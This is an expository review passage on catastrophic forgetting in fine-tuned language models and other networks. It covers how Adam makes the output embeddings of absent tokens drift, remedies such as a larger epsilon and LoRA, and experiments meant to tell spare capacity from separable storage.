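If tokens absent from the new data cause the damage, a developer could estimate the risk before training. Han and colleagues measure the share of tokens in the old text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. With the Pythia tokenizer, this share is 34% when the new data is mathematical text, 56% when it is code and 63% when it is Korean. Forgetting followed the same order in all three models they tested. In Pythia-410M, the loss on other text rose by 0.04 nats after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean.

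However, the Korean runs used a higher learning rate than the others. In a separate set of runs, Qwen trained on Korean at the rate used for code, and its loss on old text rose by 0.14 nats, less than the 0.18 after training on code, although the test texts differed somewhat. The forecast also did poorly when Han and colleagues compared different models. Across ten combinations of model and data, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold they had set in advance.

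### How Adam moves the embeddings of absent tokens

At each position, the model computes a token's score as the dot product of its internal vector h and that token's row in the output matrix. If p is the probability it gives the token, the gradient for the row is

(p − 1) × h if the token comes next

p × h if it does not

Each training step moves the output row for the correct token towards the hidden state h and every other row away from it. The other rows move in proportion to the probability the model gives their tokens. A token absent from the fine-tuning data might have a probability of only 0.001, but its row moves slightly away from h at every position, and nothing pulls it back because the token never comes next. The token's score keeps falling, which raises the loss on English text where it is the correct next token.

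With plain gradient descent, these movements would be tiny. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients:

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator from reaching zero. If the gradient g stays the same from step to step, m equals g and √v equals |g|. The size of the step is then the learning rate multiplied by

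|g| / (|g| + ε)

For a gradient of 0.000001 and the usual ε of 0.00000001, this factor is 0.000001/0.00000101, or 0.99. The weight therefore moves almost as far as one with a gradient a thousand times larger. With ε = 0.0001, the factor is 0.000001/0.000101, or 0.01, and the weight barely moves. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 would still move 91% of a full step.

Many of the output weights had even smaller gradients. The median √v in the output embeddings ranged from about 0.00000001 to 0.00000008, depending on the model. By the formula, such weights get roughly half to nine tenths of a full step with the usual ε, and less than a thousandth with the larger ε.

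Whether a gradient keeps the same sign also matters, because gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in m. Han and colleagues tracked weights over 120 steps and divided each weight's final distance from its starting point by the total distance it had travelled. This ratio averaged 0.67 to 0.90 for the weights with the smallest gradients and 0.25 to 0.43 for those with the largest, so the small gradients pushed much more consistently in one direction. The measurement combined weights from the whole model, so it supports the account of Adam but doesn't tie the effect to the output embeddings.

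The mechanism also explains why freezing the input embeddings made little difference. A token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token appears in the text. In the five models with separate input and output tables, 35% to 51% of the input embedding weights received no gradient.

A further test predicted the direction in which the absent tokens' rows would move. They should move opposite to the average h on the new text, which can be computed from the original model before training. The cosine between the predicted and actual directions was 0.40 for Qwen on Korean and 0.65 for Pythia-1.4B on mathematics, compared with about 0.03 and 0.02 for random directions. The prediction is much better than chance, but it misses a good deal of the actual movement.

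### A larger ε for the output matrix

As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose raising ε to 0.0001 for the output matrix alone. They tested this on eight models trained on Korean.

| Model | Forgetting with the usual ε, in nats | Forgetting with the larger ε, in nats | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
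| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

All eight models learned at least as much Korean as before in these runs, but results for Pythia-410M varied a good deal. With six random seeds instead of three, its average reduction fell to 33% and learning fell by 7%, because two of the six runs benefited little and learned much less Korean.

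Two other methods worked about as well in most of the models. One froze the output rows for tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the Korean text, and the other updated a row only when its token appeared in the current batch. Their success suggests that the benefit comes from stopping the drift of rarely used rows and not from some other effect of ε.

The larger ε also protected benchmark scores. After training on mathematics with 1% replay, Pythia-6.9B lost an average of 3.2 points on five tests in the ordinary run, but only 0.5 with ε at 0.00001. In a separate experiment on Korean, replay alone reduced forgetting in Qwen by 28%, the larger ε alone by 70%, and the two together by 80%.

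Han and colleagues tested five other methods that need no old data, and none matched the larger ε. Freezing the bottom six layers, for example, reduced Qwen's learning by 11% and slightly increased forgetting. They did not test self-generated replay, which also needs no old data and which Marek and colleagues found very effective.

Protecting the output matrix does not prevent forgetting when the learning rate is high enough to damage the whole network. Pythia-160M, the smallest model, learned the most Korean at a learning rate of 0.0003, but its loss on old text rose by 3.1 nats. At that rate, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients made forgetting 6% worse, and raising ε made it 22% worse. At a rate of 0.00001, the same freeze reduced forgetting by 69%. The model's size was not the main problem, because raising ε at 0.0003 also did little to reduce forgetting in Pythia-12B.

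### LoRA with a trainable output matrix

Han and colleagues also tested how much of LoRA's protection comes from leaving the output matrix alone. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean with a rank-16 adapter, and the model's loss on old text rose by 0.12 nats. When LoRA could also change the output matrix, the loss rose by 2.82 nats and the model learned less Korean. Raising ε for that matrix cut the rise to 0.25 nats, and the model learned more Korean than in either of the other runs.

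Making Qwen's output matrix trainable also separated it from the input embeddings, with which it normally shares one table. The separation did not cause the surge in forgetting, because TinyLlama, whose tables are separate from the start, forgot 16 times as much when its output matrix became trainable.

The reverse experiment, full fine-tuning with the output matrix frozen, helps isolate the effect of low rank. In TinyLlama, the loss on old text rose by 0.355 nats with ordinary full fine-tuning, 0.188 with the output matrix frozen and 0.062 with LoRA. Freezing that matrix therefore closed 57% of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Some of the rest may be due to low rank, and some may be due to LoRA learning less, since its improvement in Korean was 28% smaller than that of full fine-tuning.

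Low rank clearly mattered at LoRA's own learning rate, which was ten times higher. At that rate, full fine-tuning with a frozen output matrix raised the loss on old text by 5.13 nats and made the model worse at Korean.

These results may help explain why LoRA's advantage in Biderman and colleagues' experiments appeared on code but not on mathematics. Code uses less of the old vocabulary than mathematical text does, by the token counts, so leaving the output matrix unchanged should help more with code. Nobody has tested this in Llama-2-7B, the model used in those experiments.

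### Repair after training

Han and colleagues tested whether undoing the drift of the output embeddings after training would reverse forgetting, and they recovered almost nothing. The rows for absent tokens had moved largely together, with a single direction accounting for 66% to 81% of their squared movement in the Korean runs. Subtracting part of this shared movement reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting all of it erased 8% to 134% of the models' gains in Korean, leaving the worst-affected model worse at Korean than before training.

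The smaller, individual movements of the rows protected the old abilities. Removing them while keeping the shared movement multiplied forgetting by 1.6 to 2.4. Other changes had compensated for the output matrix's drift, much as v = 2 compensated for u = 3 in the two-weight chain, so undoing only part of the drift left those changes mismatched with the matrix.

Moving every weight part of the way back to its original value avoids this problem but loses some of the learning. In a Qwen model trained with 1% replay, moving the weights halfway back reversed 81% of the forgetting and lost 30% of the learning.

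Palit and colleagues had more success when they removed the largest direction from each matrix's update in OLMo. Han and colleagues had edited only the output matrix, while Palit and colleagues edited the whole model, which may have removed the drift and the compensation together. Their models had also learned facts about invented people rather than a new language.

### Strong directions within weight matrices

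Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for damage in particular directions within each weight matrix. They split each matrix into pieces by singular value decomposition, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did in their study of LoRA. Even a matrix of random numbers has some pieces that are stronger than others, but in a large one the strengths fall within a predictable range:

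√s × (1 − √γ) to √s × (1 + √γ)

Here γ is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and s is a scale estimated from the median strength. GPT-2 small has matrices of 3,072 × 768, for which γ is 0.25 and the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times √s. Kallel and colleagues treat pieces outside the range as a sign of learning and call them the spectral edge. Fewer than 0.2% of the pieces were outside the range before training, and about 15% were in the pretrained GPT-2.

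They trained three networks from random weights on four tasks each. One imitated the movements of a robot arm, one classified photographs, and one, a GPT-2 small, learned English, mathematical text, computer code and German in turn. After each task, they took the change in the weights and removed every part that involved an edge direction. The loss on the new task rose, while the loss on earlier tasks fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions were in GPT-2's loss on English text.

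As a control, they removed the parts involving an equal number of random directions from inside the range. This harmed the new task less and restored much less of the old ones. The edge also receives more of the weight change, so they repeated the test with both removals scaled to the same size. Removing the edge parts still harmed the new task more in 11 of 12 cases, and it lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 17 of 18.

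These results differ from those for the output embeddings, where preventing the damage did not reduce learning. In the edge directions, the same changes improved performance on the new task and worsened it on the old ones. Even before training on the new task began, its inputs had larger components along these directions. In GPT-2, their average squared component along a strong edge direction was 12 times that along a direction inside the range. Old and new inputs therefore overlapped, as in the linear associator.

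The directions mostly survived. GPT-2 kept 81% of the edge pieces from its first task through the end of the fourth, even as its loss on English rose. Kallel and colleagues argue that later training changes how strongly the network connects these input and output directions. The number of surviving directions therefore doesn't measure how much knowledge survives.

Blocking updates that involve edge directions reduced the image classifier's forgetting from 54% to 28% of what it had gained in learning each task. Protecting an equal number of other directions reduced it only to 51%. In GPT-2, blocking the edge-direction updates reduced forgetting only from 65% to 59%. Performance on new tasks fell little in either model.

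One experiment fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 on four text classification tasks. Protecting the edge reduced the rise in loss on pretraining text from 0.31 to 0.24 nats, while protecting the other directions made the rise larger. Some of the damage therefore occurs at the edge in a pretrained model too, but more than three quarters of the forgetting remained. Protecting the edge also had little effect on how much the model forgot of the earlier classification tasks.

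The largest language model Kallel and colleagues tested was GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million parameters. They also held its embeddings and output matrix fixed, so they couldn't detect the damage that Han and colleagues found there. The two studies are compatible, but neither establishes how much of the damage is in the output embeddings and how much is in the strong directions of the body. Those strong directions probably include the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found under LoRA, since intruder dimensions are among the strongest directions in a matrix.

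### Attention heads and layer depth

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that matter before and after fine-tuning in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that model with reinforcement learning. In each of the three models, they searched for a circuit, a small set of heads that together determine the answer to a chemistry question. They paired each question with an altered version, such as one with the answer options swapped, and looked for heads whose activations, when copied from the altered version into the original, changed the model's answer to the altered version's answer.

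The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. About 52% of these were also in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and 68% after reinforcement learning. The heads that dropped out after supervised fine-tuning came from every layer, with more from the middle and later layers. Heads that were more necessary to the original model did not change more than other heads.

The lower figure is hard to interpret because the circuits are so large. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265 heads. A random set of that size would include 46% of the heads in the original circuit, so the overlap was only 6 points above chance. For reinforcement learning, chance would give 51%, so the 68% overlap is a clearer result. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much of the apparent loss comes from the search.

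The circuits are also those used for chemistry questions, which resemble the new task, not for the general abilities the model forgot. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so some heads seem to have dropped out of the circuit and later returned. A head that drops out has therefore not necessarily lost its function. Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied only one model and only its attention heads. Their results fit the finding that reinforcement learning preserves more, but they are weak evidence about where the loss occurs.

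Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less even though its predictions had moved further from the original's, as measured by KL divergence on prompts from the old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict this, measured the divergence on prompts from the new task.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) report in *L2-LoRA* that a model's general knowledge lies mostly in the lower layers and its knowledge of new tasks mostly in the higher ones. Their version of LoRA therefore penalizes changes to the lower layers more strongly. It retained more pretrained knowledge than ordinary LoRA and did better on the new tasks.

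If a stronger penalty on changes to the lower layers improves retention, that would support this account of where knowledge is stored only if a stronger penalty on the higher layers retained less. Even then, the result would mainly show which layers cause forgetting when they change. Lower layers feed every layer above them, so protecting them could preserve knowledge stored higher up.

### Whether the damaged weights stored the knowledge

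The layer whose changes cause forgetting can be different from the layers that store the knowledge. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, 2022) describes an extreme case in which a network's features change order just before they reach the output layers. Masip and colleagues call this type of problem a misaligned readout. Accuracy on the old tasks would collapse even though the network lost no knowledge, and freezing the layer that reordered the features would have prevented all the forgetting.

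Freezing a group of weights can prevent forgetting only if fine-tuning would otherwise have changed them, however much knowledge they hold. So when freezing a layer prevents little forgetting, the layer may still store a lot of knowledge.

Damage to one part of a network is therefore not evidence that the lost knowledge was stored in that part. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu recovered most of the lost accuracy by training linear classifiers on networks whose deep layers had changed the most. Restoring the old values of the output embeddings recovered much less of the lost knowledge than it should have if those rows had simply held it.

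Where the damage occurs can still help explain why a model forgets. Models learned Korean equally well when the output rows for absent tokens hardly moved, so those rows didn't need to drift, and a shortage of capacity can't have caused the drift. The damage in the body is harder to interpret. Old and new tasks use the same strong directions there, either because the model lacks the capacity to separate them or because training didn't push it to, and freezing experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

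## Tests that tell separable storage from spare capacity

A pretrained model might resist forgetting because pretraining has stored its knowledge in directions that overlap little, or because the model still has spare capacity. These explanations are hard to tell apart because spare capacity reduces overlap even when training does nothing to organize what the model stores.

### Overlap between random directions

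The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 10,000. In a linear associator with random inputs of length 1, going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions would therefore cut the typical shift in an old output to a tenth.

Separation also depends on how many items share the space. If n random items share d dimensions, the squared cosines between one item and all the others add up to about n/d. For 1,000 items in 10,000 dimensions, that sum is 0.1, which gives each item an allocated capacity of about 1/1.1, or 0.91. With 10,000 items, the capacity drops to 0.5. Because the items are random, their separation in both cases comes only from the size of the space.

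Separable storage therefore differs from spare capacity only if a pretrained model's items overlap less than random items would in a model of the same size with the same load.

Geometry limits how far training can reduce the average overlap. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with n at least as large as d, the average squared cosine between pairs cannot be lower than

(n − d) / (d × (n − 1))

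The squared overlap between random vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d. The best possible arrangement lowers that average by half when there are twice as many items as dimensions, but by only a tenth when there are ten times as many. Average overlap is therefore a poor measure of organization in a crowded layer, and it matters more which items overlap. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occurred together.

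### Where the predictions differ

| Comparison | Prediction from spare capacity | Prediction from separable storage | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer pretraining, same size | More forgetting, because less room is left | Less forgetting, because storage is better organized | A better model has more to lose |
| Larger model, same loss | Less forgetting | Less forgetting | Chance overlap falls with size |
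| Pretrained against untrained, same size | More forgetting | Less forgetting | Pretraining leaves less to learn |

Comparing models of different sizes cannot distinguish separable storage from spare capacity unless researchers also measure overlap and compare it with the level expected by chance. The two explanations predict opposite results in the other two comparisons, but each of those comparisons changes something besides capacity and the organization of storage.

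### Longer pretraining at a fixed size

Longer pretraining helped Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer's image classifiers keep a newly learned task, but it led to more forgetting in Marek and colleagues' language models with 6 million parameters. Saturation might explain both results, if longer pretraining reduces forgetting while a model has spare capacity and increases it once the model is nearly full.

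*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a larger model, OLMo-1B, which is openly released and has about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

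OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This is consistent with saturation, because it was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. But the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so the amount of text was not the only difference between them.

To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a given rise in perplexity means a larger rise in loss for a model that starts lower, and the effect in nats must have been even steeper. Fine-tuning at a fixed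 learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering produced the same pattern.

Saturation poorly explains why models become more sensitive to noise with more pretraining. Noise contains nothing for the model to store, so it does not compete for room. Sensitivity also rose steadily with the amount of pretraining, whereas a shortage of room should matter little until a model is nearly full. This is evidence against the idea that fuller models are fragile because they need more precise weights. The point at which further pretraining began to make the final model worse also came earlier with larger noise or a higher learning rate. Fullness depends only on pretraining, so it cannot determine that point by itself.

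The noise experiment doesn't test separable storage either. Noise moves the weights in every direction, so it damages old knowledge however well separated that knowledge is.

Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network, where forgetting grows with pretraining for a simpler reason. The network learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. Fine-tuning then moves each learned component to the strength the new task needs, while components that pretraining has not reached stay at zero. Suppose the pretraining task needs components of strength 3, 2 and 1, the new task needs 3.5, 3 and 2.5, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences.

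| Components learned in pretraining | Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | Pretraining loss after fine-tuning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Learning the third component makes the base model perfect but the fine-tuned model worse. Forgetting increases because the network has learned more that fine-tuning can disturb. Limited capacity is not the cause, because the two tasks require different outputs for the same inputs, and this network could not produce both at any size.

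Saturation may still have contributed in Marek and colleagues' most heavily trained model. But the conflict with the image classifier results can be explained without it, because the image study measured forgetting of a task learned after pretraining, not forgetting of what was learned during pretraining.

The learning rate may also matter. When Springer and colleagues tuned it for each checkpoint to suit the new task, long pretraining eventually raised perplexity on web text for four of the six new tasks they show. The forgetting frontiers for the image classifiers covered many learning rates, including some that gave worse performance on the new task. Measuring both kinds of forgetting on one series of checkpoints, with a full frontier for each, would show whether the conflict remains.

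### Gradients from common and rare tasks

A similar kind of forgetting happens in pretraining when a model learns a little of a rare task and then loses it before the task appears again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that larger models learn rare tasks because common tasks interfere less with the rare ones.

Their theorem concerns a linear network that compresses its input into N numbers and uses them for many regression tasks at once. It limits the size of the gradient from the common tasks:

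size of common-task gradient ≤ 2 × √(λ × δ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the common tasks' combined covariance, which measures how strong their dominant direction is. δ is the part of those tasks the network has not yet captured. When λ = 1, the limit is 1 for δ = 0.25 and 0.2 for δ = 0.01.

A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which further training on them barely changes the weights. But the formula gives only an upper limit. A narrow network that has reached its best solution for the common tasks also receives no gradient from them, even though much of those tasks remains unlearned.

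Another of their results explains why the narrow network still loses the rare task. They define a feature's utility as its strength multiplied by how often its task occurs. Suppose the common features have utilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, and a rare feature has 0.05. A network with three slots keeps the first three and loses any progress on the rare feature, because each of those three has a higher utility. With a fourth slot, the rare feature competes only with the common feature at 0.02, so the network keeps the rare one.

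This is a capacity argument. The tasks in the model occupy perpendicular directions by construction, so a wider network cannot separate them further and only provides enough room for them all.

Huang and colleagues also varied the gap between appearances of a rare task while keeping its overall frequency the same. In narrow networks, learning from the rare task faded before the task returned, and longer gaps left less of it at the end of training, while wide networks retained enough for later training to build on. In the simplest case, with one unit and two tasks, G steps on the common task multiply the unit's alignment with the rare task by about e^(−2sG), where s is the step size. With s = 0.01 and a gap of 100 steps, about 14% of the alignment remains.

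To test the idea in language models, the researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted artificial tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies. In one task, each of 100 tokens stood for a hidden number, and the model had to say whether the first of two tokens stood for the smaller number. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare, and these models also did well on pairs they had not seen.

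For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers then measured the cosine between the gradient from the ordinary text in a batch and the gradient that would most improve the task. It was 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million.

These figures need to be compared with the level expected by chance, which Huang and colleagues subtracted in the linear network but not here. The models' internal vectors have 2,048 numbers at the larger size and 192 at the smaller, so random directions for a single neuron's input weights would have typical cosines of about 0.02 and 0.07, close to the reported spreads. The exact chance level depends on how many neurons each comparison combined. The near-zero overlap in the larger model is therefore not evidence of organized storage, because unrelated directions would overlap about as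 little.

The average of 0.10 in the smaller model is more informative, since random directions average zero. It suggests that ordinary text pushed those neurons in a consistent direction related to the rare task, and that this overlap disappeared in the larger model. Less crowding could explain the change as well as better organization could. The smaller model may also never have developed neurons for the task, in which case the comparison partly reflects what each model had learned. The theorem limits the size of a gradient, which a cosine doesn't measure.

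In fine-tuning, unlike in this setting, the new task supplies all the gradients and the old tasks never return. The theorem then suggests a limit on how strongly the new task's gradients can change the model. This limit is loosest at the start, when the model has yet to learn most of the new task, which would fit the early collapse in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The retention results apply less directly to fine-tuning because they depend on the rare task coming back. Huang and colleagues did not test heavily overtrained models, where a shortage of capacity should matter most.

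### Overlap between active units

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, used an overlap measure whose chance level does not fall as networks get wider. They trained small image networks with two hidden layers on pictures with random labels, then mostly on pictures with the correct labels. After each stage they listed the most active 1%, 5% or 10% of hidden units. Overlap was the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

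Two random lists of 10% of the units would overlap by about 0.1/1.9, or 5%, at any width. The measured overlap generally fell as the networks became wider, which chance alone cannot explain. At strict thresholds the pattern was less reliable, and overlap rose again in the larger networks. Noise may account for some of this, since the top 1% of a layer with 100 units is a single unit.

Wider networks also recovered better from the random labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate on the correct labels than networks of the same size trained on those labels from the start, but this gap nearly vanished in the widest networks. The gap measures how well a network learns new labels rather than how well it retains old ones. By the end, networks of every size, including those whose active units overlapped least, did poorly on the original random labels.

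Low overlap between active units therefore did not preserve the earlier learning. The second stage included some pictures with new random labels, which used the same output layer as the original labels, so training on them may have overwritten the earlier learning. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat separate active units as proof of safe storage.

Harwani and Zheng extended the training comparison, though not the overlap measurement, to language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half on a mixture that was three quarters English. They finished with a higher English loss than models that started with English. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to limited capacity, but the English-first models saw more than twice as much English. All the models also saw only 1.4 to 2.9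 bytes of text per parameter, far less than in compute-optimal pretraining, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause.

As a remedy, replacing 30% of the updates throughout training with updates on English text from the later stage lowered the English loss without enlarging the model. This again suggests that capacity was not the main limit, although the change also increased the amount of English in training.

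The unit measure is the most useful part of this work for studying fine-tuning. Researchers could apply it to a language model before and after fine-tuning and compare the result with the fixed chance level. They would also have to measure how much old knowledge the model retained.

### Width without pretraining

If spare capacity and chance overlap were enough to prevent forgetting, widening a network should help even without pretraining. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found that wider networks did forget less, in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*. They trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits rotated by five different angles, one angle after another. Increasing the width from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points. In a ResNet that learned 20 groups of photographs in turn, an eightfold increase in width cut it from 37.3 to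 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so the reduction in forgetting was not due to learning less.

Networks with about the same number of parameters but different shapes are a better test of capacity. The figures below are for the photographs.

| Layers | Width relative to the narrowest network | Parameters | Accuracy when trained on all tasks together | Average forgetting |
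|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3.72 million | 84.8% | 29.4 points |
| 16 | 4 | 3.24 million | 85.1% | 37.0 points |
| 28 | 3 | 3.58 million | 84.7% | 36.2 points |

All three networks could learn the tasks together equally well, but the wide, shallow network forgot much less when it learned them one after another. Total capacity cannot explain the difference, and chance overlap between whole gradients cannot either, because it depends on the number of parameters.

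Mirzadeh and colleagues make the same point with linear networks. A network with one layer of weights and a network with two can represent exactly the same functions and still forget different amounts. For example, the inputs a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) are perpendicular, so training a one-layer network on b leaves its output on a unchanged. A two-layer network could compute u · x and then multiply the result by v, starting with u = (1, 0.5) and v = 1. Its output is then 1 on a and 0.5 on b. Training on b with small steps towards a target of 1 raises both v and the second entry of u. Both inputs share v, which ends at about 1.2, so the output on a also rises to about 1.2.

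In the wider networks, gradients from different tasks were closer to perpendicular, and the weights moved less from one task to the next. Angles between random vectors also approach 90° as a network grows, and the main results include no comparison with them, so the results do not show that wide networks organize tasks better.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, challenged the claim that wider networks forget less. They found that it held for two-layer networks and for ResNets trained briefly on each task, but not for ResNets trained to high accuracy on each task. They argue that the briefly trained wide networks forgot less because they had learned less. That cannot explain the result in Mirzadeh and colleagues' own ResNets, because the wider ones learned each task better.

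Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for both results in *The Importance of Being Lazy*. They distinguish lazy training, in which a network's internal features hardly change, from rich training, in which they change substantially. Under the common way of scaling initial weights and learning rates, wider networks train more lazily. Under another scaling, μP, features change by a similar amount at every width.

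Graldi and colleagues trained ResNets on five pairs of photograph classes, one pair at a time, and measured the relative drop in accuracy on earlier pairs. Wider networks forgot less under the common scaling but not under μP. This suggests that width helped in the earlier experiments by making training lazier, so that features changed less, and that Wenger and colleagues' longer training let the features change anyway.

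They also varied the amount of feature learning directly, using a setting that ranged from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply. Final accuracy across all tasks was best at a setting of about 0.1 for every width, and above that setting, extra width did not help. Purely lazy training gave lower final accuracy because the networks learned each task less well.

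These experiments are evidence against explaining forgetting by limited capacity alone, because the wider networks had more parameters and forgot just as much when their features kept changing. They also limit the random-overlap argument, which applies only to unrelated directions. According to the theory that Wenger and colleagues review, the kernel that compares two inputs' gradients differs at the start of training from its infinite-width value by a random amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√width. Widening the network therefore reduces the random part but leaves the infinite-width value, which can be large for similar inputs.

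Random overlap should matter most when tasks have little in common. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* examines such a case, where each task uses digit images with the pixels shuffled in a different random order, and finds that extra width alone reduces forgetting. Two bodies of ordinary text have far more in common than two sets of shuffled images, so extra width should protect a language model less than this result suggests.

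### Pretrained and untrained networks

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found that larger size reduced forgetting only in pretrained networks, which seems to favour separable storage. But Graldi and colleagues found a similar pattern that can be explained without separable storage.

Researchers divided a collection of photographs into tasks with few or many classes. When each task had many classes, the first task worked like pretraining. With enough feature learning, the network learned features on that task that were also useful for later tasks, and its features then changed little. In this setting, wider networks forgot less and reached better final performance.

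Pretraining could therefore protect a network by making later training lazy, meaning that the features barely change because they already suit the new task. This could happen whether or not the network stores different tasks in separate directions. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare pretrained and untrained networks whose features changed by the same amount during the second task.

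### Changing overlap at a fixed size

A more direct test changes how much the tasks overlap while keeping the network the same size. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) describes one in which each task could use only a random 10% of the hidden units, so any two tasks shared about a tenth of their active units. Forgetting fell considerably and the networks learned each task as well as before, while extra width brought smaller and smaller gains.

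This supports the claim that separation reduces forgetting at a given size, although each task also had its own output classes and changed fewer weights. It does not show that pretraining produces such separation, because the researchers imposed it.

Researchers could test that with Marek and colleagues' small models, which had equal size and loss but forgot different amounts depending on their pretraining learning rate. Before any fine-tuning, researchers could measure the cosine similarity between each model's gradients on English and Spanish text in each layer. Shuffling the entries of one gradient within each layer would give the cosine similarity expected by chance.

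If the models that forget less also have less overlap relative to chance, that would be evidence that organization affects forgetting at equal size and loss. If their overlap is the same, a better candidate explanation is sensitivity to weight changes, which Springer and colleagues measured by adding noise. Earlier work cited by Marek and colleagues found that high learning rates in pretraining lead to flatter minima, where changing the weights raises the loss less. Adding noise to the same models would test that explanation too.
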